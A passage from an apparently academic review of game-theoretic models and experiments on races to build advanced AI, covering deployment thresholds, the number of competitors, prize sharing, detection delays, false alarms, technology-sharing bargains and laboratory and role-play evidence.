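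To relax this, let a be the amount by which a state's own waiting lowers the total chance of ruin. Deploying is then better than waiting if

$$V \;>\; \frac{I+aD}{p}.$$

Tan's result is the special case where a is zero, as when a second racer adds no danger in the two-by-two game. In the table, p is still 0.8 and I is still 10, and both states get a payoff of 0 if neither deploys.

| What happens if the state waits | Reduction in the chance of ruin, a | Deploys if V exceeds, with D = 100 | Deploys if V exceeds, with D = 1,000 |
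|---|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys at once, just as safely | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| There is a 10 per cent chance that the rival also waits | 0.02 | 15 | 37.5 |
| The rival deploys later, with a risk of 15 per cent instead of 20 | 0.05 | 18.8 | 75 |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that the rival also waits | 0.10 | 25 | 137.5 |
| The rival never deploys | 0.20 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The rival deploys at once, with a risk of 25 per cent | −0.05 | 6.3 | Any value |

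The cancellation is fragile when D is large. If D is 1,000, a 10 per cent chance that the rival will also wait triples the threshold, and Tan's D may be far larger.

The last row of the table describes a state that thinks its rival is less careful. A greater catastrophe then gives it more reason to deploy first, to keep the rival from doing so. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds it in how several heads of AI companies have justified joining the race. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though they can't both be right, and D then gives both more reason to hurry.

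Tan explicitly treats the rival's deployment as certain when he compares his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough shared loss makes mutual caution stable. He says that they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. This mostly restates his assumption. A race that is under way can still slow down if each side has some reason to think the other would respond.

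Tan builds on the older literature on pre-emption, which suggests a stronger argument. Suppose the value of AGI is rising and everyone knows that it will reach 37.5, where deploying is worthwhile even if the rival would never deploy. Just before then, a state would rather deploy at a tiny loss than wait and become the follower, with an expected loss of 20. Its rival can work this out and would deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at each lower value down to 12.5, where leading is no better than following.

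This is the same kind of unravelling as in a game with a known last round, and it also needs a definite starting point. If D is 1,000, that point is a V of 262.5. If AGI will never be worth that much, no state would deploy unprovoked, so there is nothing to pre-empt. The size of the catastrophe can therefore determine whether the race starts to unravel, even though it cancels out of the comparison between leading and following. Progress on safety that raised p to 0.95 would lower the starting point to 63, and a state that expected its rival to deploy safely later might deploy less safely now.

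Restraint can also lower the total risk by changing how the rival behaves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Tan's terms, *a* would then be positive. Such a commitment is hard to make credible because the firm would profit from breaking it.

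Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that revealed the danger, would slow the race. It would raise the states' estimates of D, but D cancels out, and it might speed up a state that trusted only its own precautions. This prediction holds if the disaster changes only beliefs about D. If it also made each state see even a 10 per cent chance that the other would stop, the table suggests a much larger effect.

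### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose rather than gain from AGI's arrival, but still races. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

A simple calculation shows why there might be such a number. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the winner, doom is worth −4 to every firm, and the risk of doom is 5 per cent. With n equally matched firms, AGI's arrival is worth 0.95/n − 0.2 to each. This is slightly positive with four firms and slightly negative with five, because each firm's chance of winning shrinks while its expected loss from doom stays the same. A firm that dropped out would still expect −0.2 from doom, so it does better by staying in. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model,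 the risk also rises with the number of firms, because when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, since the firms spend some of them on safety. A cap on computing power might therefore do harm when there are few firms, but help in a crowded market.

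Polborn's earlier model gives nearly the opposite result about the number of competitors. A single developer would be safe, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more competitors makes the safest equilibrium less dangerous, provided that no player values winning more than he fears catastrophe. With a π of 0.1 and an α of 30, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42 per cent with two players to 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. When there are many players, a slightly stronger technology does little for a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe would harm him just as much.

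This depends on the newcomers being no more eager than the existing players. With an α of 3, two players with a π of 0.1 face a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. Adding a third player with the same π lowers the chance to 6.1 per cent. If the third player has a π of 0.2 instead, the chance rises to 11.1 per cent, because the most eager player determines what restraint is possible. An actual race probably attracts people who are unusually eager to win, so more entrants may well increase the danger even in Polborn's model.

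Having more teams also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless, and a single unsafe team wins the short race. Han and colleagues give this as the reason unsafe development prevails over a wider range of risks in larger groups.

Tan expects the cancellation to hold for any number of players, because the shared ruin still appears in everyone's payoff. More players would make his key assumption more realistic. If each rival has an even chance of waiting, the chance that nobody else deploys is 50 per cent with one rival but only 3 per cent with five. With D at 100, going from one rival to five lowers the value at which a state deploys from 25 to 13.3, close to the 12.5 that Tan's formula gives.

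| Model | What determines the risk | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's precautions | Can increase the danger |
| Han and colleagues | How often a developer is unsafe | Unsafe development prevails at higher risks |
| Polborn | The least restrained technology | Lower danger beyond two, if newcomers are no more eager |
| Tan | How long the leader spent on safety research | The ruin still cancels out |
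| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms divide resources between speed and safety | Greater danger |

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how a new competitor affects the race. In Polborn's model, a newcomer only lowers the others' chances of winning. In the other models that show an effect, a newcomer may be the reckless one or may push the others to spend less on safety.

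### Sharing the prize

The models agree more about the effect of the prize. Players would take fewer risks if losing were less bad or winning less good. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* considers one way to achieve this, in which AI developers commit to sharing extraordinary profits.

In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears only if the follower gets a large share of the prize. When I is 10, p is 0.8 and D is 100, the follower must get 40 per cent. When D is 1,000, it must get 49 per cent. At an equal split, no state would ever deploy merely to get ahead of its rival.

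In Polborn's model, α can also describe how unequally the players divide the benefits. With two players, reducing it from 30 to 3 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 42 to 6.7 per cent. In the two-team example, where a rival's victory was as bad as a disaster, giving the loser a quarter of the prize would raise the leader's highest sustainable safety level from 0.2 to 0.3.

Sharing the prize affects players' choices differently before and after a race begins. While both players in the repeated game are cooperating, a player tempted to defect cares only about how much of the prize he could keep. If the prize is 50, and x and w are both 0.1, unconditional cooperation is stable again only if he expects to give away at least 23 per cent of the prize. Once the rival is racing, a player's choice to hold back depends on the loser's share. If the payoffs are 15, 13, 11 and 10, and holding back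 for a round gives the rival a 20 per cent chance of winning, a player will hold back only if losing leaves him with about two thirds of what he expects from continuing the race.

Tan proposes liability as a complement to sharing. A penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out, and a penalty of 2D for an unsafe deployment would make the leader wait as long as someone who counted both states' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. A smaller penalty would still raise the value at which a state deploys, though a state that expected total dominance might accept the penalty and deploy anyway.

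He insists that developers post the collateral before they deploy, because no court would survive to collect it after an existential catastrophe. A promise to share the prize is also hard to enforce. The more complete the winner's advantage, the less anyone can do to make the winner keep it, so sharing is hardest to enforce in the races where it would do the most good. To reassure a rival, a developer would have to give up control of part of the prize, for instance through joint ownership of the project, while the rival can still retaliate.

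## Hidden defection, late detection and false alarms

Punishment deters a defector only if the other player finds out in time. The thresholds for grim trigger depend on the assumption that each player sees the other's move as soon as the round ends. A rival who develops a technology in secret may profit from it for years before anyone responds. A mistaken suspicion of secret development can also end an agreement that both sides have kept.

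### How long a defection can go unanswered

Suppose that one player defects in every round, and the other goes on cooperating for k rounds before he notices and defects forever. Ordinary grim trigger is the case where k is 1. Each round of lone defection pays T and leaves a share 1 − x of the future. Writing q for δ(1 − x), the defector's total is

$$T\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-q}+q^kW.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.9, an x of 0.05 and independent losses, q is 0.855 and W is 5.33. Steady cooperation is worth 30. A player who defects unanswered earns 29.3 if it lasts 11 rounds and 30.03 if it lasts 12, so cooperation survives a detection delay of 11 rounds but not 12.

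| Loss share x | Longest delay that still deters defection, in rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 11 |
| 0.07 | 20 |
| 0.075 or more | Any |

Cooperation can survive slower detection when defection causes a permanent loss, because the defector also destroys part of his own future before the other player notices. Once x exceeds about 0.074, the threshold for cooperation without punishment, a player doesn't benefit from defecting even if nobody ever notices. If somebody defects anyway, perhaps because he has misjudged the danger, a slow response harms both players. At an x of 0.05, 11 rounds of defection by one player destroy 43 per cent of the future.

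Impatient players need much faster detection. When δ = 0.6, the reply has to come in the next round, even if x = 0.2. Deadlock also requires faster detection. With payoffs of 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, δ = 0.9 and x = 0.1, cooperation survives a delay of at most three rounds, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma above the same x would deter defection at any delay.

Unpredictable inspections can deter a defector even if they take much longer on average to catch him. When x is 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma, a 3.1 per cent chance of discovery in each round is enough, even though a player who always defected would go undetected for about 32 rounds on average. Early discovery would take away most of his gains, while very late discovery would add little to them. Without a permanent loss, the chance of discovery would have to be 11 per cent a round to deter him.

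### Systems that rivals cannot see

AI companies develop systems internally before the public or their rivals see them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model of pacing by assuming a fixed lag, L, between building a system and deploying it. A system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race undetected for a period L. If its rival then races too, the firm keeps a lead of L(1 − g) for as long as the race lasts. In the worked case, where safety advances at half of full speed, a one-year lag gives the firm a lead worth half a year of full-speed development, which raises its profits about 5 per cent above those of a tied race.

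If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag. Between the two cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium if the lag is no longer than some limit L*. At or above the upper cutoff, it is an equilibrium at every lag. The next table uses the growth and discount rates of the worked case but a constant hazard above the safety threshold. With a constant hazard, their formula gives L* directly.

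| Hazard per year | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent or less | None |
| 6 per cent | 0.9 years |
| 7 per cent | 2.0 years |
| 8 per cent | 3.5 years |
| 9 per cent | 6.1 years |
| 10 per cent or more | Any |

In the middle range, each firm paces until it sees that its rival has broken the agreement, and then races. This result requires the hazard to stay below the upper cutoff, even far above the safety threshold. In the high range, each firm can pace regardless of what the other does, which corresponds to unconditional cooperation in the share-loss model. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, so better visibility can make pacing possible but does not ensure that the firms choose it.

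Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten or eliminate the lag. They also assume that a system is harmless until it is deployed. If a system could cause a disaster in the laboratory, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned anything extra, so secret racing would be less tempting but more dangerous.

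Late news can also prevent firms from stopping a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, where stopping is irreversible, a rival learns of a stop after a random delay. Until then, the firm that has stopped loses profits to its rival and remains exposed to the danger. With the profit growth and discount rate of the worked case and a constant hazard of 25 per cent a year, both firms would stop immediately if each could learn of the other's stop without delay. If the news takes more than two and a half years on average, each firm does better to keep racing as long as its rival does, so there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

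Faster news doesn't always help in that model. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. Each firm can either stop unconditionally or carry on until it hears that its rival has stopped. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, some improvement in transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. Further improvement restores it, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to respond promptly.

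### When nobody has defected

Suppose now that monitoring catches every defection but also has a 2 per cent chance in each round of reporting one that didn't happen, and that both players see the report. A false alarm is more likely than not within 35 rounds, since the chance of avoiding one is 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49. Under grim trigger, both players defect forever after the first false alarm, even though both had kept the agreement.

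In an ordinary repeated game, a false alarm lowers each player's payoff from R to P in every later round. When defection permanently destroys part of the future, the punishment also destroys what it was meant to protect. At an x of 0.05, ten rounds of mutual defection leave 36 per cent of the future that remained when the alarm went off. If neither player intended to defect, all the danger comes from how they enforce their agreement.

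The table gives the value of the agreement with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9. Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 30.

| Loss share x | Permanent punishment | Short punishment | No punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9 | 29.3 (two rounds) | Not stable |
| 0.05 | 26.2 | 29.2 (one round) | Not stable |
| 0.1 | 26.0 | 28.8 (one round) | 30 |

One round of punishment is enough to deter a defector once x reaches about 0.004. Players lose much less under short punishment than under grim trigger because they return to cooperation before they have destroyed much of the future. When x is above about 0.074, they do best to ignore alarms, because unconditional cooperation is stable and false reports cannot interrupt it.

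When x is 0.05, even a single round of punishment is more than the players need to deter defection. If they used a public lottery to punish only one alarm in five, true or false, a player would still do worse by defecting, and the agreement would be worth 29.8.

With these payoffs, short punishments give players a reason not to punish, which grim trigger does not. At an x of 0.05, a player who refused to defect in the punishment round would give up 1 but preserve 1.2 of later value, since cooperation is about to resume. The same danger to later value that allows the punishment to be short therefore makes players reluctant to carry it out, and they need a further rule that anyone who skips a punishment sets off another.

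False alarms hurt patient players most. At a δ of 0.99 and an x of 0.05, an agreement backed by grim trigger is worth 107 instead of 300. These players would lose almost two thirds of the agreement's value by keeping a threat they don't need, since unconditional cooperation is already stable for them.

A private mistake can make players who use tit for tat, copying each other's previous move, take turns defecting. One player wrongly believes the other has just defected and defects in reply, the other copies him in the next round, and the pattern continues until another mistake breaks it. At an x of 0.05 and a δ of 0.9, this earns the players an average of 17.2 each, compared with 30 from cooperation and 5.3 from permanent mutual defection. It still destroys 5 per cent of the future in every round. A player who states his accusation before acting on it gives the other a chance to correct the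 mistake.

Players often have time to investigate an alarm before they respond. At an x of 0.05, for example, grim trigger still deters defection after an 11-round delay. If a second test of the same report has the same 2 per cent error rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's, a false alarm will pass both tests only once in 2,500 rounds on average. Independence is hard to ensure, since two intelligence agencies may rely on the same source.

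A damaging misperception helped start a missile race during the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the exaggeration was meant to discourage the United States from competing but instead prompted a rapid build-up. When the Americans discovered their error in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The discovery did not reverse the race, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

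### Knowing how far a rival has got

Monitoring can reveal a rival's capability as well as whether it has kept an agreement, and knowing a rival's capability may make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*) extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states whose capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. As before, a state's performance in the race is its capability minus the safety level it chooses.

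In the earlier model, the state with the better performance always won. In this one, a lead only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 65 per cent if m is 6, and its chance of winning approaches 100 per cent as m increases. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous because cutting safety then improves a state's chances more.

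Public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects. If the states learn that they are far apart, the leader can be more careful and the laggard has little reason to take risks. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, and the second can be stronger when small leads are decisive. In the article's main example, μ is 1.44 and a state values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 0.1. Making capabilities public then reduces the risk of disaster when m is below 6 and increases it when m is above 6.

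The risk also depends on the spread of capabilities. The risks below come from the article's formulas for a fully decisive race, with the same value for a rival's victory.

| Range of capabilities | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44 per cent | 65 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 13 per cent | 27 per cent |

In the second row, making both capabilities public doubles the risk. A state that knows only that its own capability is high can expect to be ahead, so it can choose to be safe. The danger then comes mostly from races between two weak states. When both capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, including one between two strong states.

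Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the race is never more dangerous when no state knows even its own capabilities than when each knows only its own. They consider such ignorance unrealistic, since a state will usually have some idea of what it can build.

The danger also increases if a loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. In the first row, where neither state knows any capability, the risk rises from 44 to 69 per cent if the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally. Each state's own precautions then do less to make the technology safe, but still reduce that state's chance of winning by as much as before.

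The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases. Two concern rivals with only a small gap between them. In the space race, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. The other two cases concern a large gap. According to the paper, states believed there was such a gap during the missile race and knew there was one when they accepted the treaty against nuclear proliferation. One case for each combination is too few to test the argument. The missile race also fits only because the United States believed it was behind when it was ahead.

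In this model, each state chooses its safety level once, so there is no agreement to enforce. The finding therefore isn't evidence against checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement, but it does suggest that inspectors should be careful about what they disclose. An inspector who reported only whether a developer had exceeded an agreed limit would provide the evidence needed for punishment without telling a trailing rival how close it was to taking the lead.

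### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also give a laggard a reason to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager's draft paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its discoveries.

Two states accumulate knowledge of AI over many rounds. In each round, a state that does research may make a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the loser. Under the bargain, the laggard pauses its research and the leader shares one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader keeps a discovery to itself, or the laggard resumes research, they stop cooperating for good. Where both would otherwise race, the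 bargain halves the expected number of accidents per round, because only one state tests new technology.

Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the bargain depends on the gap between them. If ordinary advances in AI bring small enough benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, either because of the bargain or because racing isn't worthwhile. If they bring larger benefits, even a distant laggard may want to race, and the leader may not fear it enough to share anything. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, only a gap of two discoveries permits a bargain. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning, and at three or more, the leader prefers to race for the same reason.

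That example assumes a payoff of 1 per round for winning and −4 for losing. If the payoff for losing is only −1, the laggard will accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader will never offer it. Higher stakes can therefore help cooperation here, whereas a larger prize usually undermined it in the earlier games. The leader offers the bargain to guarantee that it wins, and it will give up more for that guarantee when losing would be worse.

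Paying the laggard in money instead of technology sometimes works, but the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will resume research before the gap grows that large. A leader that expects the laggard to resume will stop paying even earlier, and the agreement can unravel back to the beginning. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard able to return to the race.

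Stafford and Trager also test the bargain when the laggard isn't directly monitored and can do research in secret. The bargain still holds for some payoffs, particularly when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely or damaging. An accident would also expose the secret research.

If the leader can hide its discoveries, it has to share on a fixed schedule instead. An unlucky leader may then have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. The bargain can still be an equilibrium, but it could always break down by accident, like grim trigger with false alarms. In this model, each accident does a fixed amount of harm and leaves the rest of the future intact. If accidents destroyed part of the future, the states would have more reason to keep the bargain, but a mistaken breakdown would also harm them more.

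Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty's first draft did not promise this access. The United States and the Soviet Union added the promise after other countries objected, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries could now develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

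The treaty's success is hard to attribute to technology sharing alone, because alliances also protected many of the countries that stayed out of the race. Stafford and Trager acknowledge research showing that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of the same studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Both findings are consistent with their model. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the bargain, but it also makes the laggard more dangerous if the bargain fails.

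## What experiments show about play under such risks

The models' thresholds depend on players weighing a present gain correctly against later losses and expecting others to do the same. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with volunteers playing for money. In some of these games, recklessness can cost a player his own winnings, and in others it can cost a whole group theirs. None of the games lets a defection permanently shrink both players' later rounds, so the evidence for the share-loss model is indirect.

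### A race between two companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Players competed in pairs, and each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each then saw the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

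Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback.

Two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each in all three treatments. The table gives the corresponding figure for two who always play unsafe. The predictions assume that players choose among four plans: always playing safe, always playing unsafe, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, or starting unsafe and then copying it. The observed shares cover the second round onwards.

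| Maximum risk | Players | Expected points if both are always unsafe | Predicted share of unsafe choices | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 97 | 61.2 | 100 per cent | 64.0 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 105 | 27.2 | 100 per cent | 55.8 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 136 | 6.8 | 0 | 56.4 per cent |

Two unsafe players earn slightly more in total than two safe ones when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but much less when it is 60 or 90 per cent. Yet players chose unsafe play more than half the time in every treatment, and raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent did not change how often they did so. At 60 per cent, this may be a reasonable response to the rival, because unsafe play is still the best reply to an unsafe player. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among the four plans is for both players to start safe and then copy each other, so neither should ever play unsafe.

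The higher rate in the 10 per cent treatment is only weak evidence that players responded to the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added that treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the others. The difference in rates is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the test treats the two members of a pair as independent, although each reacts to the other. A regression that accounts for this dependence and for nationality shows no clear difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe play.

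The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The effect was weaker in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned before collecting the data, which allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that analysis, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds by a third for a player who had just been safe, compared with 90 per cent in the main regression, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect how unsafe the pair's play was throughout the race.

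The effect of falling behind is less clear than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe choice, however, the estimates suggest that being ahead made another unsafe choice more likely. People who usually make unsafe choices tend to get ahead, and they may simply keep making them. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data failed to support their original hypotheses, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as cause and effect.

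A model in which players tend to adopt the plans of more successful players fits the data best when this tendency is weak. In the best fit, a player who compares himself with someone earning 40 points more adopts that person's plan only about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if they earned the same. The model therefore needs a lot of random choice to explain what people did.

This experiment has deadlock payoffs, an uncertain end and a risk that grows with reckless play, but the players don't share the loss. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player facing a rival who always plays unsafe can protect himself by starting safe and then copying the rival. He finishes half a step behind, runs no risk and earns 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 if he plays unsafe from the start. Coming second would not protect him from a catastrophe that ruined both sides. The risk also doesn't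 shorten the race, so players never have to weigh an immediate gain against the loss of later rounds.

### A computer that never forgives

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, isolated the choice between a present gain and a future loss. A hundred students at the University of California, Irvine, each played 24 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer. They knew it played grim trigger, and their screens showed the move it would make in each round. They therefore did not have to guess its moves and had little reason to be kind to it.

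Each student earned 75 points a round if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a student who defected alone earned 120. These payoffs put the usual grim-trigger threshold at 0.5, so a student who wanted the most points should have cooperated throughout if the chance of another round was above 0.5 and defected throughout if it was below. Duffy and colleagues set this chance at six values between 0.1 and 0.7, using each value four times. At 0.7, steady cooperation earns an average of 250 points and immediate defection earns 190. At 0.1, cooperation earns 83 and defection earns 123.

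The students responded strongly to the chance of another round. Only 9.5 per cent of first moves were cooperative when that chance was 0.1, compared with 76 per cent when it was 0.7. According to Duffy and colleagues, this response is much stronger than in experiments where people play each other. Uncertainty about what a partner will do therefore seems to explain part of the failure to cooperate in those experiments.

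Even without that uncertainty, only two of the 100 students made the best choice every time. Students cooperated in 48 per cent of first rounds, compared with 33 per cent under the best plan. In later rounds, they cooperated about 12.6 times on average, compared with 18 under the best plan. More than half cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game, which could only lose them points because the computer never cooperated again after a defection. Sixteen students earned less than they would have by always cooperating or always defecting.

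Some students cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping". The chance of another round was constant, so defecting later was never better than defecting in the first round. Confusion alone does not seem to explain sniping. Allowing for the chance of another round, cooperation was 28 percentage points less likely in the fourth round than in the first among students who scored above the median on a reasoning test, and 10 points less likely among the rest.

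Sniping would do more damage if defection also destroyed part of the future. The threat of that loss might not prevent sniping, because a player who suspects that the end is near acts like an impatient player, who is much harder to deter.

The experiment has an indefinite horizon and a punishment that lasts for the rest of the game. But defecting causes no shared loss, because it does not change the number or value of the remaining rounds. The results are therefore relevant to the punishment part of the model.

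### Groups that can lose everything

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 as a model of climate change. Six people each receive €40 and, in each of ten rounds, pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, there is a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the treatment, that all six lose what they have left.

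Later researchers have varied the rules. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* gave people 100 points a day for 28 days and put them in new groups of six each day, with a daily target of 300 points. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) used a fictional flood, gave each player 10 tokens, and set a target of six tokens per group member. The table compares what a player keeps if everyone contributes an equal share with what a player keeps on average if nobody contributes.

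| Game | Risk if the group misses its target | Kept if all pay equally | Average kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 90 per cent | €20 | €4 |
| Milinski and colleagues | 50 per cent | €20 | €20 |
| Milinski and colleagues | 10 per cent | €20 | €36 |
| Daily game | 90 per cent | 50 points | 10 points |
| Daily game | 60 per cent | 50 points | 40 points |
| Fictional flood | 80 per cent | 4 tokens | 2 tokens |

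Most of Milinski and colleagues' groups missed the target. That makes sense at a risk of 10 per cent, where members do better by paying nothing, but even at 90 per cent only about half the groups succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people paid more when the risk was high, but that most groups fell just short. Groups that fail this way do worst, since at a risk of 90 per cent, members who have each paid €19 can expect to keep only €2.10, about half of what they could have expected to keep by paying nothing.

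At a 90 per cent risk, selfishness alone doesn't explain these failures. If the other five members have paid €100 in total, the sixth does better to pay the missing €20, since he then keeps €20 for certain instead of having a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40. But if the others have paid so little that he can't make up the difference, whatever he pays is wasted. Everyone paying an equal share and everyone paying nothing are therefore both equilibria, as mutual restraint and mutual defection often are in the share-loss model. A member who expects the group to fail whatever he pays has no reason to contribute, just as a player whose rival is already racing has no reason to hold back if joining in would add no further danger.

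*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when members could express how they felt and what they expected, as one would expect if trust is the main difficulty. This held even when members came from different cultures. Communication had no effect on genuine free riders, but it helped willing members keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* links uncertainty over timing both to members matching one another's behaviour and to sharper divisions.

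Experience with the game may also matter, and the daily experiment gave people four weeks of it. The risk was 90 per cent for one fortnight and 60 per cent for the other, in an order that varied between people. According to *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, Szekely and colleagues ran the experiment in Spain in 2018, and Vriens and colleagues repeated it there in 2020. Szekely and colleagues concluded that collective risk promotes cooperation and changes social norms. The replication, *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, used the same design to compare behaviour before and after the arrival of Covid-19. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from that of anything else that changed in those two years.

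Players in these games risk a shared loss, but none of the games makes that loss permanent in the model's sense. In the original game, disaster can strike only once, after the tenth and last round. In the daily game it can strike 28 times, but it takes only that day's points, and everyone starts the next day with another 100. The groups also change daily, so nobody can punish a particular partner. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023) models an indefinitely repeated version, but its players also get a new endowment each round.

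*Cooperation in the face of disaster* studies something closer to a continuing relationship. It kept people in the same groups of four for 20 rounds without telling them how many rounds there would be, and compared a game without losses to versions with a risk of loss. Players couldn't plan around a known last round, but they weren't told the chance of continuing either. Each may have assumed a different δ, so the experiment cannot test a particular threshold.

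### Role-playing the AI race

Role-playing games allow more realistic choices than laboratory experiments but give less control over what causes the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. A typical session had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 sessions included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Teams choose their actions at the same time and can keep some secret.

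When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Rival states sometimes negotiated near the end, under time pressure. Even when they reached an agreement, one side often broke it in the closing minutes with a cyberattack or military force. In one example, a company signs a treaty to stop advancing AI capabilities until safety research is complete, then continues in secret. The best outcomes came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification.

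The late betrayals resemble sniping and may have a similar cause, since players know that a workshop has to end. Real governments would not expect such a definite end unless they believed that one side was about to win.

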